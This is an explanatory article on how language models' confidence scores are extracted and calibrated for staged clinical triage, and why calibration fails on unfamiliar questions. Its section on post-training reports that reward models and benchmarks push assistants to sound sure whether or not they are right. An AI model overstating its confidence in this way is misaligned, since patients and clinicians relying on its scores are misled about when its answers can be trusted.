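# Confidence estimates of language models on unfamiliar clinical questions, and the triage errors they cause

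## Confidence, calibration and staged triage systems

A language model that answers a clinical question can also supply a *confidence score*, a number usually between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. Developers use these scores to build *staged systems*, in which a first stage settles some cases and passes the rest to a later one, such as a larger model, a literature search or a clinician. Triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care, is a natural place to try such systems because clinics receive many messages and few of them are dangerous. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians read 2,000 text messages from American Medicaid patients and found a hazard in 165.

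Suppose a 58-year-old man texts his clinic that his chest has felt tight on and off since the morning. A language model assigns the message one of the four urgency levels used in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026): monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. The model picks "24 to 48 hours" with a confidence score of 0.93. The clinic's threshold is 0.90, so the system sends the advice to the patient. If the score had been below the threshold, the system would have put the message in a nurse's queue instead. The nurse sees only the messages the system defers, so if the tightness is a heart attack, nobody at the clinic is in a position to notice.

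In most practices today, a medical assistant or care coordinator reads messages first, and Basu and colleagues note that these staff are often scarce where the backlog is worst. The volume is also growing. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* that English patients submitted 8.3 million online consultations in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier.

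The rule in the example is the standard one. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state it for emergency departments in *CRS-Triage*. With a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, the system issues its prediction if $s \ge \tau$ and defers if $s < \tau$. Under this rule, *coverage* is the share of cases that the first stage settles, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. If 700 of 1,000 messages clear the threshold and 35 of the 700 get a wrong level, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 5%, a figure that excludes the 300 deferred messages.

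A working version appears in Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, which sorts lung nodules on CT scans into benign and malignant. The language model never sees the scan. It receives one templated sentence giving the nodule's size, position and eight radiological features, and it returns a confidence $c$. The system then converts $c$ into a probability of malignancy,

$$\hat p = \sigma\big(A \cdot \mathrm{logit}(c) + B\big),$$

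where $\mathrm{logit}(c)=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. This conversion is called Platt scaling. The constants $A$ and $B$ come from a *calibration set*, a batch of cases with known answers, and so does the threshold. If $\hat p$ lies far enough from one half in either direction, the language model's verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a neural network trained on images. The language model settled 76.5% of cases. Islam and colleagues ran their comparisons on five models, among them Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

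Some systems instead estimate the chance that a message is dangerous, rather than the chance that an answer is correct. In the workflows that Basu and colleagues tested, clinicians review the messages that the first stage flags as hazardous, and unflagged messages don't get that review. Flagging still depends on a threshold chosen on earlier cases. Basu and colleagues chose their thresholds on 710 messages and fixed them before testing on the 2,000 messages.

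### Where a score comes from

Language models have no single built-in confidence score, so researchers extract one in four main ways. These differ in how much computation they need and, above all, in how much access to the model they require.

**Answer-token probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a letter from A to E, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied, so long answers score low just because they are long. Ten tokens at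 0.9 each give $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens, which brings the score in this example back to 0.9.

Token probabilities require nothing extra if the model's supplier returns them, but fewer and fewer suppliers do. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither interface returned them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude has never returned them and that Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.1 Pro. Hsiao could still obtain them from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's interface rejected a request for them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can still read them directly. What researchers know about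 this kind of score therefore comes mostly from open models and older commercial ones. Even when the scores are available, they can be awkward to use. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that between 65% and 94% of the scores from Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini were above 0.99, so a threshold would have to separate them by their third and fourth decimal places.

Stated confidence is a rating that the model gives of its own answer when prompted. Bentegeac and colleagues requested an answer letter and a rating from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) first obtained an answer, then prompted the model to rate the question and answer together. The method needs only text, so it works on every model, and on most closed ones it is the cheapest option available. Its weakness is that the ratings cluster. All nine models that Bentegeac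 and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, the most accurate, gave typical ratings above 80, in multiples of five.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's stated confidence. When Hsiao added a warning about past overconfidence and asked for reasoning before the verdict, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. The task was checking claims against documents, not answering clinical questions, but there is no obvious reason why clinical prompts would be different. A clinic that rewrites its prompt may therefore find that its old confidence threshold no longer fits.

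**Agreement among repeated samples.** Most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, put each of 94 ultrasound quiz cases 20 times to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. The simplest score is the share of runs that gave the commonest answer. A finer one uses entropy, a measure of spread:

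$$R_H = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that chose option $i$ and $k$ is the number of options. With five options, the answers AAABB and AAABC both have a majority share of 60%, but $R_H$ is 0.58 for AAABB and 0.41 for AAABC, where the dissent is more scattered. Han and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence: if 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average rating of 80%, A receives 12 × 80 / 20 = 48 points.

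Free-text answers must be compared by meaning, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* groups answers that imply each other and computes the entropy over the groups, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Like stated confidence, agreement scores need only the model's text, but they multiply the cost by the number of runs, and with slow reasoning models they also make the patient wait. They also measure consistency, which is only a proxy for correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in all 20 runs gets a perfect score.

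A *probe* is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, that estimates whether a model's answer is or will be right. Its input is the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces while processing text. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), linear probes performed well given how little computation they need at the time of use. Probes can pick up information that the model's text omits. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of answers, right or wrong, while probes on the same items distinguish right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

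*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that no leading commercial interface exposes hidden states, which a probe needs. A hospital can therefore probe an open-weight model, but only the developer can probe a closed one. A probe must also be trained on questions with known answers, which ties it more closely to a particular set of questions than any of the other methods.

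Results for one kind of confidence score are weak evidence about another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Comparisons have not settled which kind of score is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

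### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be good in two separate senses. They have good *calibration* if they match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are correct. They have good *discrimination* if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. To see the difference, suppose a model has answered ten triage questions, six of them correctly, and two methods have scored the answers.

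| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 4 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

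$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ groups and $N$ is the number of answers. Score A has three groups. The four answers at 0.98 are all right, a gap of 0.02. Two of the three at 0.95 are right, a gap of 0.283. None of the three at 0.92 is right, a gap of 0.92. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.283 + 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.37, which is dreadful. Score B has a single group, with a score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60, and its ECE is zero.

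The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under score A, the four right answers at 0.98 score higher than all four wrong ones, which gives 16 points. The two right answers at 0.95 score higher than the three wrong ones at 0.92, which gives six more, and their two ties with answer 7 add one. The total is 23 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.96. Under score B every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The probes on small models mentioned above reached 0.6 to 0.8.

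Score A is far more useful for a staged system because it ranks the answers almost perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated. A threshold of 0.97 would accept four answers, all of them right. Score B is calibrated on average but does not rank the answers at all, so any threshold accepts all ten or none. Taking A's numbers at face value is still dangerous, because a clinic that set the threshold at 0.90, expecting at most one error in ten, would accept all ten answers, including four errors.

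A developer can recalibrate A with a few labelled answers. Replacing 0.98 with 1.00, 0.95 with 0.67 and 0.92 with 0 brings the ECE on these ten answers to almost zero. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed. Platt scaling makes the same kind of correction with a smooth curve. Neither method can separate B's correct answers from its incorrect ones, because B gives every answer the same confidence and any remapping would do so too. The correction for A is based only on these ten questions.

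ECE also depends on how the scores are grouped. Many researchers use ten fixed groups of equal width, from 0 to 0.1 and so on. All of A's scores would then fall in the top group, and its ECE would be 0.35 instead of 0.37. That difference is small, but ECE has a more serious weakness: a method can reduce it to zero by giving every answer the overall accuracy as its score, as B does. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also objects that ECE does not distinguish calibrated but uninformative scores from scores that separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

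Many studies also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower values are better. The Brier score reflects both properties at once, so it is hard to interpret alone. Score A gets 0.34 and score B gets 0.24, so B looks better even though it is useless. After rescaling, A gets 0.07.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination, as measured by AUROC, deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because users cannot learn from a ranking how far to trust a given answer. Do Rosario and Atef hold that the ability to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones is what justifies routing. Do Rosario and Atef seem to be right about staged systems whose thresholds are set from labelled cases. Discrimination limits how much such a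 system can gain from deferring, while calibration determines whether the confidence value used as a threshold matches the actual rate of correct answers at that value. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Among the open models that Testoni and Calixto tested on clinical questions, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC and was also among the worst calibrated.

Do Rosario and Atef distinguish two uses of AUROC in triage studies. It can measure how well a score separates emergencies from other messages, or how well it separates the model's correct answers from its mistakes. Papers report both under the same name. Deferral depends on identifying likely mistakes, and a model may be good at spotting emergencies in general without giving any indication of which ones it has missed.

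### Urgency levels and triage errors

Triage scales differ in how many levels they have and what response each level triggers. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse uses vital signs and judgement to assign one of five levels, from I (most critical) to V (least critical). The chatbot test by Ramaswamy and colleagues used four levels, and the text-message study by Basu and colleagues used eight, from self-care to emergency services.

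*Under-triage* means assigning a patient to less urgent care than the case needs, and *over-triage* means assigning more urgent care than needed. The man with the tight chest, told to see a doctor within two days, would be under-triaged if he was having a heart attack. Under-triage delays treatment, while over-triage mainly wastes staff time and beds, so designers often weight them differently. Qiang and colleagues penalize each error in proportion to the number of levels by which it misses, at a higher rate for under-triage. How much higher the rate should be is a value judgement that data can't settle. An ordinary confidence score doesn't include these penalties. A score of 0.93 estimates the chance that the assigned level is right, but doesn't show how the remaining 0.07 is divided between more urgent and less urgent levels.

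An under-triage rate computed over all visits can be low even when triage misses many critically ill patients, because most visitors are not critically ill. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, where nurses had assigned the triage levels. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of the visits and over-triaged 28.9%, but the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients.

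The correct triage level is itself an estimate. Sax and colleagues inferred it afterwards from the treatment each patient received, which the triage nurse could not have known. Basu and colleagues had three physicians label each message independently, and their agreement on whether a hazard was present was 0.82 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Definitions of under-triage also vary. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed four studies of triage tools in primary care and found under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, but the study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgencies that could have caused harm. Every calibration figure for triage depends on these choices, because "right" in the formula means agreement with the reference the researchers chose.

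### What counts as an unfamiliar question

Machine-learning researchers usually call an input *out-of-distribution* if it differs from the model's training data. That definition is nearly impossible to apply to commercial language models because outsiders do not know what the training data contained, but researchers can look for indirect signs. Han and colleagues compared accuracy on 72 ultrasound cases published before February 2025 with accuracy on 22 published later, reasoning that a model was unlikely to have memorised the later ones, and found no significant difference. With only 22 later cases, a difference would have had to be large to reach significance.

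For a staged system, it is more useful to compare a question with the calibration set than with the training data, because the rescaling and the threshold both come from the calibration set and the clinic can inspect it. From here on, an *out-of-distribution question* is one of a kind that is absent from the calibration set or rare in it, even if similar questions appeared in the training data. For example, a textbook case that appears all over the internet is out-of-distribution for a clinic that calibrated its system on short text messages. A message written after the model was trained is still in-distribution if the calibration set contains many like it.

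A calibration set of several hundred messages can still contain few examples of each type of hazard. Basu and colleagues used 710 messages to choose their thresholds. If hazards were as common there as in the test messages, the set contained about 59 of them. The physicians used eight hazard categories, including cardiac, obstetric, behavioural and environmental, so there would be an average of about seven examples per category. That is too few to tell whether a score of 0.9 means the same for a pregnant patient as for a diabetic one.

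Wording and case mix can differ even when the illnesses are the same. Basu and colleagues compared their real messages with 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59% of the real messages and 20% of the scripted ones, and hazards made up 8% of the real messages and 66% of the scripted ones. A threshold chosen on the scripted scenarios would be applied to out-of-distribution questions as soon as it was deployed.

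## Why calibration on one set of questions may not hold on another

Calibration is a property of a model and a set of questions together, so a change in the questions can spoil it even if the model stays the same. Suppose a clinic's questions fall into several kinds, such as common complaints and rare ones. Among the answers that receive a score $s$, accuracy is an average over those kinds:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(\text{right} \mid s, k).$$

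Among answers with confidence score $s$, accuracy is an average of the accuracy on each kind of question $k$, weighted by that kind's share of the answers. An overall calibration check measures only this average, for one mix of questions.

Suppose that when a model gives a confidence score of 0.9, it is right on 95% of common questions and 60% of rare ones. If six common questions get that score for every rare one, accuracy is (6 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 7, or 90%, and the score looks perfectly calibrated. If the mix is one to one, accuracy falls to 77.5% and the error rate more than doubles, from 10% to 22.5%, even though the model and its accuracy on each type of question are unchanged.

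When the ratio of rare to common questions in a clinic's inbox rises, the ratio at each confidence score rises by the same factor. An obstetric clinic that adopts a general practice's threshold could easily see a sixfold change in this ratio for some complaints. The harm would be small if the model seldom gave a score of 0.9 to questions it handles badly, because few rare questions would then have that score.

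Real confidence scores can mix groups of answers that differ in accuracy. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) fitted a confidence predictor to the open model Qwen3-8B and corrected it within each topic. On computer-security questions, answers scored between 70% and 80% were right 74.7% of the time, about what the scores implied. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. These figures imply that the less accurate group made up about two-fifths of the answers in that band. If its share doubled, accuracy in the band would fall to about 59%. Sorting the questions by subject, the obvious way to look for such groups, would not have separated these two, because both consisted of answers to computer-security questions.

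In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on one mix of subjects holds on others. They used two older models, PaLM2-Large and LLaMA-65B, and MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. LLaMA-65B had a lower calibration error on the whole test than on most of its subjects, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. They then chose a threshold on the full mix that should have made 90% of accepted answers right, and applied it to new mixtures of the same subjects. At least 90% of accepted answers were right in 64% of the new mixtures for PaLM2-Large and in 59% for LLaMA-65B.

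The calibration of recent models also depends on the question set. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, assigns probabilities to answer options that the user lists and writes no text. TypeSafe AI trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports that answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 were right 93.4% of the time on examination questions, 87.8% on questions about research abstracts and 75.9% on difficult published cases. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports 98.3% for the same probability band on another set of questions. However, a set's difficulty for one model is a poor guide to its difficulty for another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with its default reasoning setting, was right on 85.9% of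 its answers in that band on the examination questions, 86.0% on the abstract questions and 91.1% on the published cases, the set on which Jev did worst.

The problem predates these systems. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration gets worse on shifted data even where accuracy partly holds up, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts. Later work found that larger models and larger training corpora tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on such data, but Jev's figures suggest that this tendency gives little assurance about any particular set of questions.

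A score that was calibrated within each kind of question would stay calibrated if the mix of questions changed. For example, if answers scored 0.9 were right 90% of the time on both common and rare questions, they would be right 90% of the time in any mix of the two. Researchers call calibration within each of a list of groups, which may overlap, *multicalibration*. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that a multicalibrated score stays approximately calibrated on a new mix, provided that the change can be described in terms of those groups. Somebody has to name the groups in advance and label enough cases in each. A calibration set with about seven hazards per category, like the one estimated above for the text-message study, is too small for that, and the method can't help with a kind of question that the set lacks.

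### Changes in prevalence and in the right answer

In all these examples, the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question stays the same. Statisticians call this *input shift* or covariate shift. A clinic can also face *prevalence shift*, a change in how common emergencies are. This shift can be corrected exactly if emergencies look the same as before.

The correction comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a message describes an emergency are the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how much more often emergencies produce such a message than other cases do. If only the prevalence changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the likelihood ratio stays put and a risk estimate $p$ becomes $p'$, where

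$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In a clinic where 5% of messages are emergencies, a message with an estimated risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Before a message is read, the odds that it is an emergency are 0.053 in that clinic and 0.25 in one where 20% of messages are emergencies, which is 4.75 times as high. In the second clinic, the corrected odds for the same message are 0.111 × 4.75, or 0.53, and the corrected risk is about 35%. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the same correction as a shift in log-odds. In Roitman's worked example, a content filter's calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.15 when the share of unsafe posts rises from 20% to 35%.

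The correct confidence in an answer depends on the prevalence of emergencies. At 5% prevalence, the score for answering "not an emergency" to this message should be 0.90. At 20%, it should be about 0.65, and a system that still reports 0.90 will accept an answer it should have sent to a nurse.

When prevalence falls, the error reverses and risk estimates become too high. In Basu and colleagues' study, the prevalence of hazardous messages was 66% in the scripted scenarios and 8% in the real messages. A message with a 90% risk at 66% prevalence would have a risk of about 29% at 8%. This calculation assumes that hazardous messages are worded similarly in both sets, but the scripted ones contained far fewer colloquial expressions. Because both prevalence and wording changed, correcting the odds for prevalence could fix only part of the error.

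The right answer can also change, which statisticians call *concept shift*. Suppose a revised guideline lowers the blood pressure at which a pregnant patient needs assessment on the same day. Advice to see a doctor within two days then becomes wrong for patients whose readings fall between the old limit and the new one. If these patients account for 5% of the answers with a confidence score of 0.9, and the model previously got all of them right, accuracy at that score drops from 90% to 85% on the day the guideline takes effect.

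The messages and scores have not changed, so the staff could not detect the drop from the incoming data. They would have to know about the revision or label new cases under it. Multicalibration over groups of messages does not help, since the messages are the same. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to this kind of change by defining groups on inputs and outcomes jointly.

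### Temperature scaling and what it leaves unchanged

The standard repair for poor calibration is a formula with one adjustable constant. Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the deep networks of the time were often miscalibrated and that *temperature scaling* was a simple and effective correction. A model computes a number $z_k$ for each option $k$, and the correction divides all of these numbers by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

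$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence by moving the probabilities closer together. The developer chooses the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers in the calibration set. With two options and $T = 2$, the correction takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The two-option correction is Platt scaling with $A = 1/T$ and $B = 0$.

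In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) applied scaling to two small open models. Before scaling, the stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was badly overconfident. It gave confidence above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions and got 65.6% of those right. Scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.386 to 0.068 on the English questions and from 0.486 to 0.035 on the Arabic ones.

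For the first model, the best temperature was 8.7 on the English questions and 10.9 on the Arabic ones. For the second, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, it was 3.4 on the English questions and 5.7 on the Arabic ones. The question sets also differed in subject, level and number of options, so Mariya does not attribute the gap to language. Each model's English temperature would probably have left it overconfident on the Arabic questions.

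Recalibrating a model on one set of questions can make its confidence estimates worse on another. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They recalibrated token probabilities without labelled answers, by checking whether a second response agreed with the first. When calibration and test questions came from the same set, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.197 to 0.069. When they applied the correction from one mathematics set to another, the ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected scores. Between general-knowledge sets, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.290 to 0.180. It is hard to see how anyone could have known in advance whether the correction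 would help or hurt on a new set.

Corrections of this kind also leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, as the rescaling of score A did in the ten-answer example. If a function $g$ always increases, then $g(s_1) > g(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1 > s_2$, so AUROC cannot change. The choices open to a staged system also stay the same, because a threshold of $g(\tau)$ on the corrected score accepts the same answers as a threshold of $\tau$ on the original. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with this reasoning on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of instruction-tuned models from 0.41 to 0.26, while their AUROC stayed at 0.83. For reasoning models, the ECE rose from 0.30 to 0.33 and the AUROC stayed at 0.88.

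There are small exceptions, where recalibration changes how answers rank by confidence. Zollo and colleagues used a step function, which gives neighbouring scores the same value, and the resulting ties may explain why average AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. Temperature scaling with more than two options can also reorder questions. A question with probabilities 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 initially ranks above one with 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0, but at $T = 2$ its top probability drops to 0.39 while the other's stays at 0.50. The odds correction for prevalence also reorders answers, because it raises confidence in "emergency" and lowers confidence in "not an emergency".

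No single correction curve can fix the scores in the example with common and rare questions either, because both kinds receive 0.9. The correction would have to take the kind of question into account. On specialist questions, confidence scores can also become less reliable at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and rescaling cannot fix that.

Confidence scores may be of little use even when scaling gives them a low calibration error. After scaling, Jais had an ECE of only 0.042 on the Arabic questions, but nearly all its scores were close to 0.3, roughly its overall accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.58. A clinic could not have used those scores to choose which answers to defer.

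### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* appears to offer a stronger guarantee. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and under one assumption the set contains the right answer at least as often as the user specifies, however poor the model's probabilities are. In the usual version, which Mariya describes, the developer computes $1 - p$ for each of $m$ calibration questions, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $q$ is the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these values. The set for a new question includes every option $k$ whose probability $p_k$ satisfies $1 - p_k \le q$.

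With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the man with the tight chest, a model might give 0.70 to "24 to 48 hours", 0.20 to the emergency department, 0.08 to "within weeks" and 0.02 to monitoring at home. The set would contain the first two options, and a cautious system could defer any case whose set has more than one option.

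The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question were as likely to arrive in any one order as in any other. The new question's value of $1 - p$ is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 values, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee needs no other assumption, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the model. But if the calibration questions came from a general practice and the new one comes from an obstetric clinic, the new value may tend to be among the largest, and the argument fails. Reweighting the calibration questions to resemble the new ones can, in principle, restore the guarantee.

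Even when the questions are exchangeable, the guarantee applies only to the average over all of them. The sets could contain the right answer for 95% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, and the average would still be 90% if there were six common questions for every rare one. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 77.5%, as it was for the ordinary score.

Mariya's results are consistent with the theory. When calibration and test questions were drawn at random from the same pool, the share of answer sets containing the right answer was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. Meeting the target required large sets. At a target of 90%, Qwen's sets for the English questions held 63% of the options on average, and a quarter of them held every option. Jais's sets for the Arabic questions held 89% of the options. A set that lists nearly every urgency level is likely to include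 the right one but gives a clinic little to act on.

### Post-training and overconfidence

Language models have calibration problems of their own, starting with how developers train them. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. But several later studies have found that *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, damages calibration.

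A common way to train assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model, trained on people's preferences, grades the assistant's replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct, so the assistant learns to sound sure. Most benchmarks encourage the same habit by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, a point Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense credit to Kalai and colleagues (2025). A model with a 20% chance of guessing right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

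Reasoning models are further trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that confidence rose and overconfidence worsened during this training. The models already had an ECE above 0.3 on mathematics before it began, so the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues saw may not extend far beyond simple question formats.

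The damage is at least partly reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on correct examples gave an ECE of 0.034, while reinforcement learning on the same data gave 0.135. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so supervised training seems to have undone some of its effect. But the training data covered all seven test tasks, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to other questions. Temperature scaling is a weaker remedy. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a model trained on preferences was still overconfident at high scores after scaling.

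Other researchers reward calibration directly. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence $p$ before and after reasoning. The reward for the second confidence was $1 - (p - c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when $p$ equals the true chance of being right. On a mathematics set, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way had less than half the ECE it had with the best competing method. On question sets outside the training distribution, the method had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA but not on SimpleQA. Jev was trained with a similar aim, but its average probability exceeded its accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points on every medical set that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tried.

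If a model's confidence is always high, it can match the model's accuracy only on easy questions, so its calibration may not hold on unfamiliar ones. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, Zollo and colleagues found that calibration error rose substantially as accuracy fell, for both token probabilities and stated confidence.

### Stated confidence that hardly varies

Stated confidence is especially prone to losing calibration on new questions because models use so few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. When the researchers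 raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed clustered near the top.

Calibration is fragile when a model's confidence ratings bunch around one value. By the averaging formula, if most answers get the same rating, accuracy at that rating is close to overall accuracy. A rating of 95 can then be calibrated on a set where the model gets 95% right, but on a harder set accuracy drops and the rating barely moves. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) gives an extreme example. It compared three models' confidence with that of dermatologists on 318 cases. The models' average ratings for their leading diagnoses were between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and the ratings hardly varied with the dermatologists' confidence. The correlations were 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini.

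Confidence ratings bunched near the top of the scale can still be useful, because small differences among them can carry information. GPT-6 Sol rated 93.2% of its answers at 0.9 or higher on the examination questions that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used, and those answers included 180 of its 237 errors. But when the researchers raised the threshold until it accepted only about half the answers, 94.2% of the accepted answers were right, roughly the same as for Jev. A threshold that fine has to be set using labelled cases, and it leaves little room for error if the questions change.

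### Errors that repeat across samples

Estimating confidence from agreement among repeated samples avoids the model's habits in stating confidence as a number, but it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

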